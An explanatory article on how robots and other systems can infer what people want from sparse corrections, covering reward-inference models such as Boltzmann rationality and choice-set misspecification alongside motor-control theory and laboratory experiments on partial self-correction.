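# Inferring what people want from the few corrections they make

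## What a correction can tell an observer

A correction is an act by which a person changes what a system is doing or has produced, such as pushing a robot's arm aside, rewriting text or code that a program wrote, taking over the wheel or pressing stop. Engineers would like to use corrections as evidence about the person's goal, so that the system does better next time without anyone having to write the goal down in full. But correcting takes effort, so people fix what matters to them and stop when further fixing is not worth it. Both a correction and the absence of one are therefore incomplete evidence about the goal.

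A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, passing over an open laptop and fairly high above the table. The person at the desk pushes the arm sideways so that the cup passes beside the laptop, but does not change its height. This example combines two tasks from a user study in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021). In one task, the robot carried a cup over a laptop, and in the other, it carried the cup so high that it might break if it fell.

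The person who pushed the robot presumably did not want coffee above the laptop. It is less clear how far from the laptop they wanted it, since they may have stopped pushing once the danger looked tolerable. The height they wanted is even harder for the robot's software to infer. The height may have been fine, or too high but not worth a second push, or the person may have been watching the laptop and never noticed it.

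How a robot should act in its next task depends on why the person pushed its arm, but a single push changes many things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. They tried to teach four models to avoid a laptop that stood next to a harmless cup. From motions of the arm alone, all four learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, rather than the laptop specifically. When the researchers kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model came close to the right rule. They generated the example motions themselves, so the result concerns what can be learned from such data, not how ordinary users behave.

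### Four readings of the same push

The simplest way to use a correction is to treat it as a demonstration and copy what the person did. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to train self-driving software. A human driver watches the software drive, takes over when they judge the situation unsafe, and steers back to safety. The method records only the driver's actions during the takeover as examples to imitate. On a road full of stationary cars, the software learned faster and more stably than with an older algorithm that used a weighted coin toss to decide, at each moment, whether the human or the software was in control.

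In the cup example, the demonstration reading treats the whole new path as the target, including its height. It is the usual form of the literal reading, which treats the corrected result as exactly what the person wanted and everything they didn't change as approved.

There is evidence that human corrections are unreliable examples for a system to copy. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analysed about 40,000 steps of human intervention, found that interventions were worse than ordinary human demonstrations and did not consistently leave the robot better placed to finish its task. The corrections also differed from what the trained software ended up doing, though partly because people and software often had different workable ways of doing the same job. Copying may also fail to carry over to the next task, since *OopsieRecover* (2026) reports that it generalises only where the system has collected enough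 corrections in similar situations.

*BEE* (2026), a method for training robots on millimetre-scale manipulation, only partly copies the human. A model estimates how a person would correct a proposed action and how consistent that correction would be along each dimension of movement. The robot stays close to the human where corrections agree and has more freedom where they vary. This should help with accidental movements. It seems less suited to the height of the cup, because if nobody bothers to change the height, corrections will agree about that too, and their agreement will be mistaken for approval.

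A more modest reading is that the person prefers the new behaviour to the old. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) applied this reading to 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They did not assume that the corrected motion was the best one available. When they compared the original and corrected motions as wholes, the mismatch between the inferred goal and the true one averaged 0.70 (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect match). Comparing the motions at 30 matched points along the way reduced the average to 0.07. Their models had trained on corrections with known goals, so these results test how much corrections reveal about goals under favourable conditions.

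The same choice comes up with text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a user may improve a draft only partially, leaving it far from the ideal. Training a model to reproduce the edited draft then teaches it the wrong target. Reading the edit as a preference assumes only that the edited draft is better than the original, which is still true, but it doesn't show where the ideal lies.

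Another approach ignores the content of the correction and penalises whatever came before it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the step just before an intervention a score of −1 and every other step 0, then trains the system to collect as few penalties as possible. The motivating example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. Software that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations. On simulated control tasks, the method did two to three times better on average than the best variants of the copying approach, and its advantage was larger when the intervening expert was poor.

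Giving every intervention the same penalty assumes that the timing of interventions tracks how badly the system is doing. But intervening takes effort, so a tired supervisor lets faults pass, and each of them scores 0, the same as good behaviour. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, also objects that a uniform penalty discards how the person corrected the robot and what they wanted. In the cup example, the penalty marks the approach to the laptop as bad but doesn't record which way the person pushed.

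On the effort-limited reading, a person deciding on a correction weighs the improvement against the force, time, attention or thought it takes. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model a supervisor who compares the action they would take with the action they expect from the robot, and who tends to step in only if their own is better by more than a cost c. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. People are less likely to intervene if the jar is plastic, even though the robot moves the same way, because less is at stake.

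On this model, if a person could have corrected the robot but stayed silent, their silence is evidence that its behaviour was tolerable, but not that it was right. The height of the cup may still be a fault, but one that matters less than c. Motor control theory gives an independent reason to expect people to behave like this. Under its minimal intervention principle, an optimal controller corrects deviations only when they interfere with the task. The model's weak point is c, which Korkmaz and Bıyık set by hand, tuning it in their simulations to keep the share of interventions below 30%. An observer with the wrong c will misjudge how much evidence silence provides.

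### Rewards and noisy choices

To compare these readings exactly, researchers write the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves the person's goal. Losey and colleagues use a weighted sum. The robot measures certain features of a path, such as its length, its height above the table and its closeness to the laptop, and the reward is

reward(path) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

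The robot has a list of features but must infer their weights θ, which only the person knows. Unlike a memorised path, learned weights also apply in new situations. If a person pushes the arm closer to one table and the robot raises its weight on closeness to tables, it will also pass closer to a second table, where nobody has corrected it. This works only if the right feature is on the list.

Planning goes from a reward function to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way and infers a reward function from behaviour. For that the observer needs some account of how people's choices depend on their goals, and the usual one is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

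P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, and the number β sets how reliably they do so. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose the person at the desk cares about the laptop and can either leave the arm alone or push it aside. The path over the laptop scores 0 and the path beside it scores 1. With β = 2, the probability of a push is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. With β = 0.5, it is about 0.62.

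An observer reasons in the other direction, from the push to what the person wants. A second kind of person might care nothing for the laptop and dislike detours, so that the path beside it scores −0.5. At β = 2, this person would push with probability 0.27. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely and then sees a push, Bayes' rule gives 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), a 77% chance that the person cares about the laptop. At β = 0.5, the same push raises the chance to only 59%, because erratic people more often push for no good reason. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether someone chooses carefully or cares a great deal.

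Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula for a person who settles for "good enough", with an average reward a fixed amount below the best. The formula is the maximum-entropy distribution for such a person, which means it assumes as little as possible about how they choose beyond that average. A person who settles for less has a lower β. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) objects that models of this family treat corrections as the output of an optimisation, when people correct with an intent that depends on the task and the interaction.

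### Options, and the robot behaviour each one stands for

Rewards are defined over robot behaviour, so they don't directly score human acts such as a shove or the press of a button. Jeon and colleagues connect the two with a framework they call reward-rational choice. It specifies the set of options the person could have chosen from, which is often implicit, and a grounding function that maps each option to the robot behaviour it would bring about. Given both, the observer can apply the noisily rational formula to almost any human act.

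For a physical correction, the options are all the displacements the person could have given the arm at that moment. The grounding turns a displacement into a complete path. It keeps the start and end of the planned path fixed, moves the touched point to its new position, and smoothly bends the neighbouring stretches to fit. A half-second push therefore counts as a choice of one whole path over all the others a push could have produced.

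The framework also shows that several of the readings can include the same final path for the cup but differ in the options the person chose it from. In the demonstration reading, the options are all possible paths, at every height, so the height of the new path is as deliberate as everything else about it. In the preference reading, the only options are the old path and the new one. If both run at the same height, the height cancels out and the observer learns nothing about it. Treating the push as a choice among all possible pushes gives an intermediate result. The person could have pushed down as well as sideways, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence about the height they want. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort the extra push would have taken, which enters the formula only if the observer subtracts it from the reward.

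An emergency stop is an interruption, a correction that halts the system without showing what it should have done. The person can either press the button or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat doing nothing as choosing the path the robot had planned, and pressing the button as choosing the path so far followed by standing still for the rest of the allotted time. If the person presses the button, the observer may conclude that standing still from then on is probably better than what the robot was about to do. But if the person stops an arm carrying a cup of coffee just short of a laptop, the observer can't conclude that they wanted the cup held there.

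One problem with this grounding is that it uses the robot's actual plan, which the person usually cannot see. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the supervisor reacts to what they expect the robot to do. If someone stops an arm that was about to turn away by itself, the correction reveals more about what they feared the robot would do than about the goal.

When a person could have nudged the arm but presses the stop button instead, that choice can itself be informative. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice, and treat it as another noisily rational choice.

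### Wrong guesses about the options

The observer doesn't know which options the person considered, and guessing at them can badly distort the inference. Suppose the desk example has a third option, pushing the cup sideways and down, and a lower path is worth an extra 0.5 to a person who wants the cup lower. With β still at 2 and effort ignored, that person would push purely sideways with probability 0.26, and a person indifferent to height would do so with probability 0.47. An observer who started at even odds and saw a purely sideways push would be 64% confident that height does not matter to the person. But if the arm was too stiff to push down, or the person never thought of doing so, both kinds of person had only the original two options. Both would then push sideways with probability 0.88, and the observer should have stayed at 50%.

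*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the error with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging, having overlooked a cheaper packet that held more. An observer who assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the paper's simulations, a person took the best route available to them across a small grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the reward function from that route while holding a mistaken list of the person's options. The researchers measured the harm as regret, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than one with the right list.

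Some mistakes in the robot's list of the person's options were harmless on average. Expected regret is exactly zero if the person would pick the same route from the robot's list as from their real options, and the robot's list is as likely to be too long as too short. Regret was much higher when the best route was missing from the person's real options and the robot's list both included routes the person did not have and omitted routes they did. Mean regret was then 2.06, with a worst result of 24.7, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained every route the person could have taken. In one such high-regret run, the person had two poor routes and took the better one. The other was not on the robot's list, so the person appeared to have chosen the worst route available, and the robot inferred that they liked lava and long routes.

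Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer err towards assuming people had more options rather than fewer. They drew most of their option sets at random on toy maps, so their figures are weak evidence of how often real supervisors cause each kind of error, but the advice seems sound as protection against the worst case. It can mislead when options take effort, because an option that takes too much effort to be worthwhile is nearly the same, for inference, as one the person never had. An observer who lists "push it down as well" but ignores the effort of pushing will wrongly infer that people approve of every height they didn't bother to change.

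## Motor control theory: why efficient controllers leave some errors alone

An observer who treats a missing correction as evidence needs some reason to believe that people leave errors alone to save effort, and not just out of carelessness. Motor control theory, the study of how the nervous system produces movement, provides a reason for the simplest case, a person correcting their own arm movements.

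People who repeat a movement usually achieve its goal, but hardly ever move in the same way twice. From one attempt to the next, their individual joints vary more than the result the joints produce together. When an experimenter disturbs the movement partway, people adjust to reach the goal but do not necessarily return to their usual path. Older models could not easily explain this because they divided movement into a planning stage, which picks one of the many paths to the goal, and an execution stage, which follows that path. The execution stage receives only the path, so it has no information about which details of the path matter for the goal.

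Todorov and Jordan (2002) proposed in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* that allowing this variation is the best strategy for a system with noisy muscles and senses. Noise disturbs the movement in every direction. Under their minimal intervention principle, the best controller corrects only the disturbances that interfere with the task, and the rest remain as visible variation. They set out the mathematics in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*.

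### The cost still to come

The theory describes movement as feedback control. The state is the variables that describe the body at a given moment, such as the hand's position and speed and the force in the muscles. The control signal is the command to the muscles. A feedback controller is a rule that keeps turning the latest estimate of the state into a new control signal. Each moment of the movement adds a penalty that combines task error and effort, and the best controller has the lowest expected total penalty.

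Whether a deviation matters depends on what happens later, so the theory uses the optimal cost-to-go, written V here. This is the expected cost from now until the end of the movement, assuming the best possible control.

Suppose two fingers press on a plate and their forces should add up to 10 newtons. The controller can adjust each finger once, by u₁ and u₂. Each adjustment misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 40% of its size, the same ratio that Todorov and Jordan used in six of their ten simulations. If the total starts out wrong by e, and the penalty for effort is 0.04 times the squared adjustments, then

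expected cost = (e + u₁ + u₂)² + (0.16 + 0.04) × (u₁² + u₂²)

The best adjustments are u₁ = u₂ = −e / 2.2, which reduce the expected cost to e² / 11. This minimum is the cost-to-go, and it depends only on the total force. If the fingers press with 6 and 4 newtons, the total is right and the best controller does nothing. A controller that aimed for 5 and 5 would change each force by one newton, which would typically make the total wrong by about 0.6 newtons. If both fingers press with 6.1 newtons, the total is 2.2 newtons too high. The best controller reduces each force by one newton and leaves an average excess of 0.2 newtons, because removing that too would raise the expected cost.

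### From redundancy to correction

Todorov and Jordan call a deviation redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go, or future cost, unchanged. Pressing one newton harder with one finger and one newton softer with the other is redundant. So is any change of arm posture at the end of a reach that keeps the fingertip on the target. Earlier in the reach, fingertip position alone does not determine whether a deviation is redundant, so the definition uses future cost. They define a correction as the component of control-produced motion that points against the deviation.

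Their argument linking the two covers a wide class of systems, including realistic models of limbs. It assumes that the effort penalty grows with the square of the control signal and that the noise grows in proportion to the signal. The best control signal is then

u = −Z⁻¹Bᵀ∇V, where Z = R + Σ CᵢᵀHCᵢ

Here ∇V is the slope of the cost-to-go at the current state and H is its curvature. B describes how control signals move the body, R is the penalty for effort, and the matrices Cᵢ describe how noise grows with the signal. The controller pushes the state toward lower cost-to-go, and pushes less hard when effort is penalized more or when noise raises the expected cost-to-go more.

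If the state deviates from the average by a small amount Δx, the slope becomes roughly ∇V + HΔx, so the control signal changes by about −Z⁻¹BᵀHΔx. If the cost-to-go is flat in the direction of the deviation, and its slope is the same all along that direction, then HΔx is zero. The control signal doesn't change, and nothing opposes the deviation. If the deviation leads to states with a higher cost-to-go, the change in the signal tends to oppose it. A deviation towards states with a lower cost-to-go tends to grow, because the controller exploits it.

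The published derivation omits a factor of ½ when it expands V, which makes the change in cost and the size of the correction look more alike than they are. The omission does not affect the result that deviations in flat directions go uncorrected. But the converse is false, because a costly deviation can also go uncorrected if the muscles cannot act on it at that moment. An observer would see the same lack of response in both cases.

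### Effort and noise

Correcting a redundant deviation gains nothing, takes effort and adds noise. Most models of movement assume signal-dependent noise, meaning that muscle force fluctuates more when the command to the muscle is larger. A needless correction can therefore disturb something that was already right, as it did with the total force on the plate.

In the finger example, noise adds 0.16 to the penalty on adjustments and effort adds 0.04, but only the sum affects what the controller does, so the two contributions can't be told apart from its behaviour. Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, point out that most experiments have the same problem because noise rises with effort. O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, separated the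 two by having people share a force between fingers that differed in noise and effort, and concluded that people try to minimise both.

The case for noise is less secure than the case for effort. In *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) modelled a shin muscle with 200 motor units, each consisting of a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives. Randomness within the muscle could not explain most of the variability in force, or why it grows as the command gets stronger. They attribute much of the variability to how the nervous system controls force, and criticise modellers for treating the amount of noise as a free parameter. Todorov and Jordan adjusted the noise in their model until the overall variability roughly matched experiments.

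The minimal intervention principle can hold without this kind of noise. Removing the noise terms from Z leaves the effort penalty R, so the controller still makes no correction in flat directions. But there would no longer be a basis for the claim that needless corrections make people less accurate as well as more tired. *A computational theory for the production of limb movements* (Guigon, 2021) simplifies the theory in another way. Controllers designed without information about the noise can produce the same patterns of variation, provided that the noise grows with the signal and the controller has a good estimate of the state.

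### What the simulations added

The derivation applies to small deviations. To test larger ones, Todorov and Jordan generated 100 random control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, for which they could compute a near-optimal controller. Each problem ran for 50 time steps, and at every step they tried 100 random deviations. At all time steps, the more a deviation raised the cost-to-go, the more strongly the controller tended to correct it. The states also varied less along dimensions where task errors were penalized more heavily.

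In these problems, the cost-to-go had a similar shape to the task cost, so an observer could infer fairly well from the controller's corrections what the task required. However, the researchers had set the task cost to apply throughout the movement and grow steadily. When only the final position counts, what the controller corrects midway also depends on how errors at that point would affect the final position.

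Two further simulations used a pair of weights sliding along a line, each with its own noisy motor and with feedback that arrived 50 milliseconds late. In the "difference" task, the weights started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere along the line. They always stopped close together, but where they met varied a lot between attempts. In the "sum" task, they started together and had to stop with their midpoint at zero. This time the midpoint varied little and the distance between the weights varied more. The weights and motors were the same in both tasks, so the different goals caused the change in what varied.

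In another simulation, a weight followed an S-shaped curve through two intermediate targets, called via points, to a final target. Its path varied least at the via points. When the researchers made one via point smaller, by increasing the penalty for missing it, the path varied less there. They report a closely matching result in people.

### Why following a good path can make things worse

The average of those S-shaped paths is smooth and goes through every target. Todorov and Jordan prove that requiring a controller to follow this average path as closely as possible generally makes it perform worse on the original task.

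The simplest case involves two costs. Let T be the expected cost of the original task, and let D measure the expected distance from the recorded path. A controller minimises T + λD, where λ sets how much the path matters. Suppose an engineer raises λ to λ′, and the best controller's costs change from T and D to T′ and D′. Each controller is the best for its own setting, so

T + λD ≤ T′ + λD′

T′ + λ′D′ ≤ T + λ′D

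Adding these inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(D′ − D) ≤ 0, which means the movement stays at least as close to the recorded path as before. The first inequality then gives T′ − T ≥ λ(D − D′) ≥ 0, so the cost of the original task cannot fall. Todorov and Jordan use a geometric argument to prove the result for any number of costs.

A controller that follows a recorded path makes corrections the task doesn't require, however good the path is. In a simulated throwing task, Todorov and Jordan took the average path of the best controller, marked ten points along it and built a second controller to pass through them on time. The hand began each throw from a slightly different place, so the second controller had to bring it back to a path that the throw did not require. Liu and Todorov (2007) make the general point in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*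 that choosing values for details the task leaves open is suboptimal, however one chooses them.

This counts against reading a correction literally, with the one observed path as the goal. A robot that copies the corrected path of the coffee cup may put effort into holding the cup's height and so be less accurate near the laptop, where a spill would do damage.

We can't tell from a single path which of its details matter. We might be able to tell from many repetitions by a person, since the paths should be similar where the task requires precision and vary elsewhere. But this works only if noise has disturbed every dimension of the movement. If a robot arm carries a cup at exactly the same height every time, we can't tell from its paths whether anyone cares about the height.

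The loss from following a path may also be small. A robot with strong, precise motors loses little by making unnecessary corrections, and when a person's task is to trace a curve, the path is the goal. People may have some preference about the path even when the task doesn't specify one. In an experiment that Todorov and Jordan discuss, a distorted display made straight reaches look curved without moving their endpoints, and people changed their movements enough to undo about a quarter of the distortion. Todorov and Jordan suggest that people mistook the distortion for a change in how their commands moved the arm, but admit that the right interpretation is far from clear.

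The dispute exposes a weakness in the theory. If people correct something that looks irrelevant, a theorist can always add it to the cost and call it relevant. Guigon notes that experimenters can't easily measure how much weight people give different costs. The minimal intervention principle therefore makes firm predictions only when something other than the corrections, such as the experimenter's instructions, determines the cost.

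### Variation without any correction

A person can also control where errors occur without correcting any of them. Tensing the muscles on both sides of a joint (co-contraction) can make the joint four to seven times stiffer. A stiff joint resists disturbances mechanically, before the nervous system can detect an error.

Berret and Jean (2020), in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, simulated an arm with two joints and six muscles whose commands were all fixed before it moved. The task was to point to any place along a line. They penalised variation across the line but not along it. The endpoints scattered mostly along the line, as the minimal intervention principle would predict, although the controller received no feedback during the movement. Berret and Jean call this a "no intervention principle".

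So variation in dimensions that don't matter isn't enough to conclude that a controller has been selectively correcting the others. The variation still reflects the task, because the plan stiffened the arm where accuracy mattered, but an observer can't tell from it when the person acted or whether they responded to errors at all.

Stiffening a joint through co-contraction can take a lot of effort. In Berret and Jean's simulation of a quick 40-degree bend of the elbow, heavy co-contraction reduced the standard deviation of the endpoint from 3.35 to 1.89 degrees, but took about 17 times as much effort. Co-contraction makes more sense when feedback is slow or the surroundings are unpredictable. *Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty* reports simulations of a pendulum in which co-contraction reduced the total effort for some tasks.

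In *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* (2024), Berret, Verdel and colleagues analysed a simple stabilisation task with no internal noise. The best stiffness was zero if a disturbance was certain or impossible, and rose steeply once there was any doubt. They also had people point while a device sometimes twisted their wrist, and the results supported the prediction that people stiffen more under uncertainty.

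People probably combine stiffness with feedback. Berret and Jean themselves say that feedback corrects large disturbances. Timing can help tell the two apart, since stiffness resists a sudden push immediately, while feedback corrections that depend on the task begin after roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. Berret and Jean also propose testing people who have lost sensation in their limbs, without letting them see their arm as it moves. If their endpoints still scattered along the line, feedback could hardly be the cause.

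Uneven scatter can have other causes. In Liu and Todorov's model, noise is three times larger along the direction of the control signal than across it, which can stretch the scatter by itself. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (Sternad, Park and colleagues, 2010) shows that the choice of coordinates can also change the results of a variability analysis.

People who supervise machines also take precautions. Someone who lowers a robot's speed limit or clears the laptop off the desk will have less to correct later. When they don't intervene, it is partly because of those precautions, which an observer who looks only at corrections during the task will miss.

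### From a person's own arm to someone else's robot

An observer who applies the minimal intervention principle to supervision has to assume that the supervisor judges deviations by their future cost. In motor control, the cost-to-go is the future cost if the same controller continues to act as well as possible. But a supervisor who pushes a robot and lets go has to predict what the robot will do next. The relevant cost is therefore the one the supervisor expects, given how they think the robot will behave and whether they expect to step in again. They may ignore a large error because they trust the robot to recover, or correct a small one because they expect it to grow.

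The person must also notice the error. Someone moving their own arm can feel where it is, and their nervous system can use its commands to the arm to predict where it is going. Someone supervising a robot usually relies on sight alone. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) observes that existing methods assume people can accurately judge whether a correction is necessary, so the methods can treat a lack of intervention as an endorsement. These methods also assume that people correct a robot once it strays too far from the goal, without considering whether the robot's behaviour changes how far people will let it stray.

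A quadratic effort penalty is close to zero for a tiny correction, so the best controller responds at least slightly to any error in the total force on the plate. But stepping in usually takes a supervisor some fixed effort, however small the correction, because they have to attend, decide and reach for the arm. If any adjustment in the finger example carried a fixed penalty of 1, correcting would be worthwhile only when the total was wrong by more than about 1.05 newtons. The person would leave smaller errors alone, even though those errors still mattered to them.

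So a supervisor's silence is weaker evidence of indifference than an uncorrected error is in the basic motor theory. Even in people's own movements, an uncorrected error can matter. Liu and Todorov found that people only partly corrected their reach when the target moved late, and attributed some of the shortfall to a conflict between hitting the target accurately and coming to a steady stop.

The theory also describes skilled movement, whereas supervisors may have little practice. In an experiment with eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely, *Q-OIL* found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled. If supervisors know that their corrections often don't help, they have a reason to hold back, much as the motor system does because of noise. But the experiment does not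 show that larger corrections are less accurate, as they would be with signal-dependent noise. The argument from effort applies more easily to supervision, because pushing a robot takes some effort whether or not the push is accurate.

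## Laboratory experiments on people correcting their own movements

The minimal intervention principle describes an ideal controller, and people may not behave like one. To test whether they do, experimenters secretly introduce an error into a person's movement and measure how much of it the person corrects. The experimenter sets the goal and knows the size of the error, so there is less doubt about whether the error mattered.

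Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2017), in *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, asked 16 people to point to the balance point of a dumbbell on a screen, drawn as two discs joined by a 24 cm line. In a third of the trials the discs were the same size, so the balance point was the middle of the line. In the rest, one disc's radius was about one and a half times the other's, and people had to judge how far the balance point lay towards the larger disc. The standard deviation of their final answers was 0.40 cm when the discs were equal and 1.02 cm when they were not.

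A mirror hid each person's hand, and the cursor that represented their fingertip disappeared as they reached. In two-thirds of the test trials, the researchers shifted the cursor sideways by about 0.5 or 1.5 cm before it reappeared near the line. People then had three seconds to adjust. In a questionnaire at the end, they showed no awareness of the shifts.

People left about 3% of the shift uncorrected when the discs were equal and about 16% when they were unequal. In both kinds of trial, they stopped adjusting after 1.6 seconds on average, so they hadn't run out of time. They also didn't gain anything by stopping early, because the adjustment period always lasted the full three seconds.

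Acerbi and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of adjusting against a benefit that shrinks as they become less certain, because neither uncertainty nor effort alone would produce this difference. If adjusting took no effort, someone unsure where the balance point lies would still move the cursor all the way to their best guess. Effort alone would make people stop equally short in both kinds of trial if they acted only on their best guess and ignored how unsure they were.

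### Why stopping short cost so little

Each trial earned up to 10 points, according to the formula

score = 10 × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the balance point and σ is 0.41 cm. An answer 0.41 cm off earned 6 points, and one much more than 1 cm off earned nothing.

Suppose a person's answers scatter around the balance point in a bell curve with standard deviation s, and an uncorrected error moves them all sideways by b. Their average score is then roughly

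10 × σ / √(σ² + s²) × exp(−b² / 2(σ² + s²))

If 16% of a 1.5 cm shift is left uncorrected, b is 0.24 cm. With unequal discs, this lowers the average score by only 0.09 points, from 3.73 to 3.64, because most answers were already off by more than that. With equal discs, the same error lowers the average by 0.6 points. In the experiment, people averaged 3.32 points with unequal discs and 7.36 with equal ones, and the size of the shift did not significantly affect either score.

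Acerbi and colleagues made their own estimate of how many points people would have lost in the clear trials by leaving as much of the shift uncorrected as they did in the uncertain ones. They took people's answers from unshifted trials with equal discs and added the average errors left uncorrected with unequal discs. This lowered the score by 0.97 points. The true loss was probably smaller, because their estimate was almost the same for half-centimetre shifts (0.93 points) as for shifts three times as large (0.99), although leaving 16% of a small shift uncorrected should hardly affect the score. Random variation in the measured errors may have inflated both figures. Even if the true loss was 0.6 points, stopping short would have lowered the score about seven times as much in the clear trials as in the uncertain ones.

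### The cost of adjusting

To explain the behaviour, Acerbi and colleagues fitted a model in which people minimise a loss made up of targeting error and a weighted adjustment cost:

loss = −exp(−(r − s)² / 2σ²) − α × exp(−(r − r₀)² / 2σ_adj²)

Here r is the person's final answer, s is the true balance point and r₀ is where the cursor was before the adjustment. The first term inverts the score, so it falls as the score rises. The second term, weighted by α, grows as the person moves the cursor away from r₀, and σ_adj sets the distance over which it grows.

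People don't know s, so the model averages the first term over all the places where they think the balance point could be. If they are nearly certain, the averaged loss has a narrow, deep dip at their best guess, and it is worth moving the cursor almost all the way there. If they are unsure, the dip is wide and shallow, so moving the last few millimetres reduces the loss too little to be worthwhile.

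For 13 of the 16 people, α averaged 3.1 and σ_adj averaged 2.8 cm. For the other three, the adjustment cost was almost constant, so it gave them little reason to stop short. The adjustment cost rises slowly over these distances, so an α of 3.1 doesn't mean people cared three times as much about effort as about accuracy. With the average values, moving the cursor 1.5 cm adds about 0.41 to the loss, equivalent to about four points. That seems a lot for such a small movement, but the weights varied widely between people, so the averages may describe few of them well.

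The model depends on the shape of the targeting term. Many models of movement square the error instead, as the example of two fingers pressing on a plate did. Acerbi (2014), in *Complex internal representations in sensorimotor decision making*, shows why this cannot explain the result. If m is the average of the positions a person thinks possible, the expected squared error is

(r − m)² + variance

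The variance is the same wherever the person leaves the cursor, so uncertainty raises the expected loss without changing the best answer. If the adjustment cost is squared too, the best answer is

r = (m + αr₀) / (1 + α)

This leaves a fraction α / (1 + α) of the shift uncorrected, however uncertain the person is. To leave 3% uncorrected, α would have to be about 0.03, and to leave 16%, about 0.19. But the same people did both kinds of trial in a mixed order, so α is unlikely to have differed between them. The score formula avoids this problem because it stops penalising extra distance once an answer is far off.

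The experiment reveals much less about the adjustment cost. A power function fitted about as well as the curve above, so we can't tell exactly how the cost grows with the size of a correction. The experiment reveals even less about any fixed cost of starting to correct, because people also adjusted their answers in unshifted trials and so would have incurred that cost with or without a shift.

Acerbi and colleagues interpret the cost as effort, but leave open whether that means energy, time or computation. Participants were unlikely to be trying to save time, because every adjustment period lasted three seconds. Moving a finger another quarter of a centimetre takes hardly any energy, so the effort might be attention or planning. But the researchers neither measured nor varied mental effort, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of it a correction takes.

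People might also have misjudged where the cursor was, since they could feel that their finger was somewhere else. Acerbi's analysis makes this unlikely, because the misjudgement would have left the same fraction uncorrected in both kinds of trial. An aversion to risk is harder to rule out, as is the possibility that people mistook the reappearing cursor for a new clue to the balance point.

A more recent conference presentation, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026), gives some support for this kind of model. The researchers reanalysed a variety of published experiments. Squared costs did not describe behaviour best in any of them, and most of the best-fitting cost functions included the effort of moving. They also found that it can be hard to tell from behaviour whether effort costs or prior beliefs are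 responsible, but that data from several levels of uncertainty can separate the two.

Partial corrections make a person's goal harder to infer. Suppose a system puts the cursor 1.5 cm to the right of a person's best guess, and the person, working with unequal discs, moves it back by 1.26 cm. An observer who takes the cursor's final position as the goal will be 0.24 cm off, in the direction of the system's original placement. Dividing the movement by 0.84 would correct this on average for these trials. But with equal discs, people moved the cursor back by about 1.46 cm, so the same adjustment would overshoot by 0.23 cm. To choose the right factor, the observer has to know how sure the person was, which a single correction doesn't reveal.

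### Which hand corrects the error

The goal can also affect which part of the body makes a correction. In *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, Diedrichsen (2007) had ten people hold a robotic device in each hand and reach 10 cm upwards and forwards. In one session, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, the hands moved a shared cursor, shown midway between them, to a single target. After training, one of the devices pushed a hand left or right in half of the trials.

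When each hand controlled its own cursor, only the pushed hand made a correction. When the hands shared one cursor, both made a correction, and the response of the hand that wasn't pushed was detectable 190 milliseconds after the movement began. Sharing the correction saves effort. To bring the shared cursor back by 1 cm, the two hands' movements must add up to 2 cm. If effort grows with the square of the movement, moving one hand 2 cm takes 4 units of effort, while moving both hands 1 cm takes only 2. With separate cursors, moving the second hand wouldn't help and would make it miss its own target.

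The pushed hand corrected less of its own error when the other hand was helping. Someone who watched only that hand might wrongly conclude that the person cared less about reaching the target.

In some trials, Diedrichsen hid the cursor during the reach, so the sessions differed only in what people believed they were controlling. Both hands still responded when people believed they were moving a shared cursor. When nothing pushed either hand and both hands controlled one cursor, errors in one hand offset errors in the other. The correlation between the hands' sideways endpoints was −0.81, compared with −0.22 when each hand had its own cursor.

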